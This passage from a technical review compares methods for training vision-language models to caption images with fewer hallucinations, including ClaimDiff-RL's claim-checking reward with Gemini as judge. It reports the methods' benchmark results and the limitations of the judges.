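The training data also differed greatly. CLIP-DPO used 750,000 pairs, mostly captions written by MobileVLM models. RLAIF-V used LLaVA's own responses to 4,000 prompts in each of four rounds, with at most two pairs per prompt, for a total of no more than 32,000. Response lengths are also unknown, so some of the reduction in hallucination may come from models saying less. This is least likely for RLAIF-V, because its coverage fell by less than one point.

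### Judges for current models

Much stronger policies need a judge that can still find their mistakes. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-32B to write long captions with online reinforcement learning, using Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. Gemini compares the policy's caption with a reference caption, lists the factual differences, and checks each one against the image. It can find errors in either caption or both, and it rates the severity of each error with weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6.

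With D differences and total error weights E_A for the policy's caption and E_B for the reference, the two versions of the reward are

$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2 \times 1.6D}, \qquad R_{\text{policy only}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6D}$$

Suppose there are four differences, and the policy makes one severe error while the reference makes two mild ones. The relative reward is 0.53 and the policy-only reward is 0.75. The relative reward encourages detail because the policy can gain by correctly describing what the reference got wrong.

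When Gemini gave each caption one overall score, hallucinations again fell quickly, but captions became much shorter and left out more facts. The average score on CAPability, a benchmark of detailed captioning, fell from 69.5 to 67.9, or to 65.8 when Gemini had no reference caption. The relative reward raised the average to 71.5. Scores rose from 44.1 to 49.8 on counts and from 57.9 to 64.2 on spatial relations, two areas where contrastive scorers are weak.

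Checking claims makes the trade-off between accuracy and detail adjustable but doesn't remove it. With equal weights for all errors, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. With heavier penalties for severe errors (weights of 1, 1.5 and 2), hallucinations fell to 1.32 and missing facts rose to 0.92.

Even this judge makes frequent mistakes. Human experts agreed with 87% of the roughly 300 Gemini labels they checked. Gemini's counts had a rank correlation with GPT-5.2's of only 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts. Gemini found an average of 1.52 hallucinations per caption when given a reference caption but only 0.97 without one, about a third fewer. The same model also provided both the training reward and the final error counts, which may make the trained policy look better than it is. The method is also expensive, since eight captions for each of 10,000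 images require 80,000 judgments in a single pass.

In work published in 2026, contrastive scorers are used more often to select data than to judge which response is better. Qiu and colleagues use CLIP to weight pairs whose labels come from elsewhere, and Li and colleagues use it to sort training pairs, while a linear layer on Qwen3-VL provides the reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* takes some of its images from LAION, a dataset filtered by CLIP score. PSRD still uses a contrastive scorer to choose between texts, but the scorer is retrained first, and the policy models date from 2023 and early 2024. These few papers can't establish what developers do in unpublished training.
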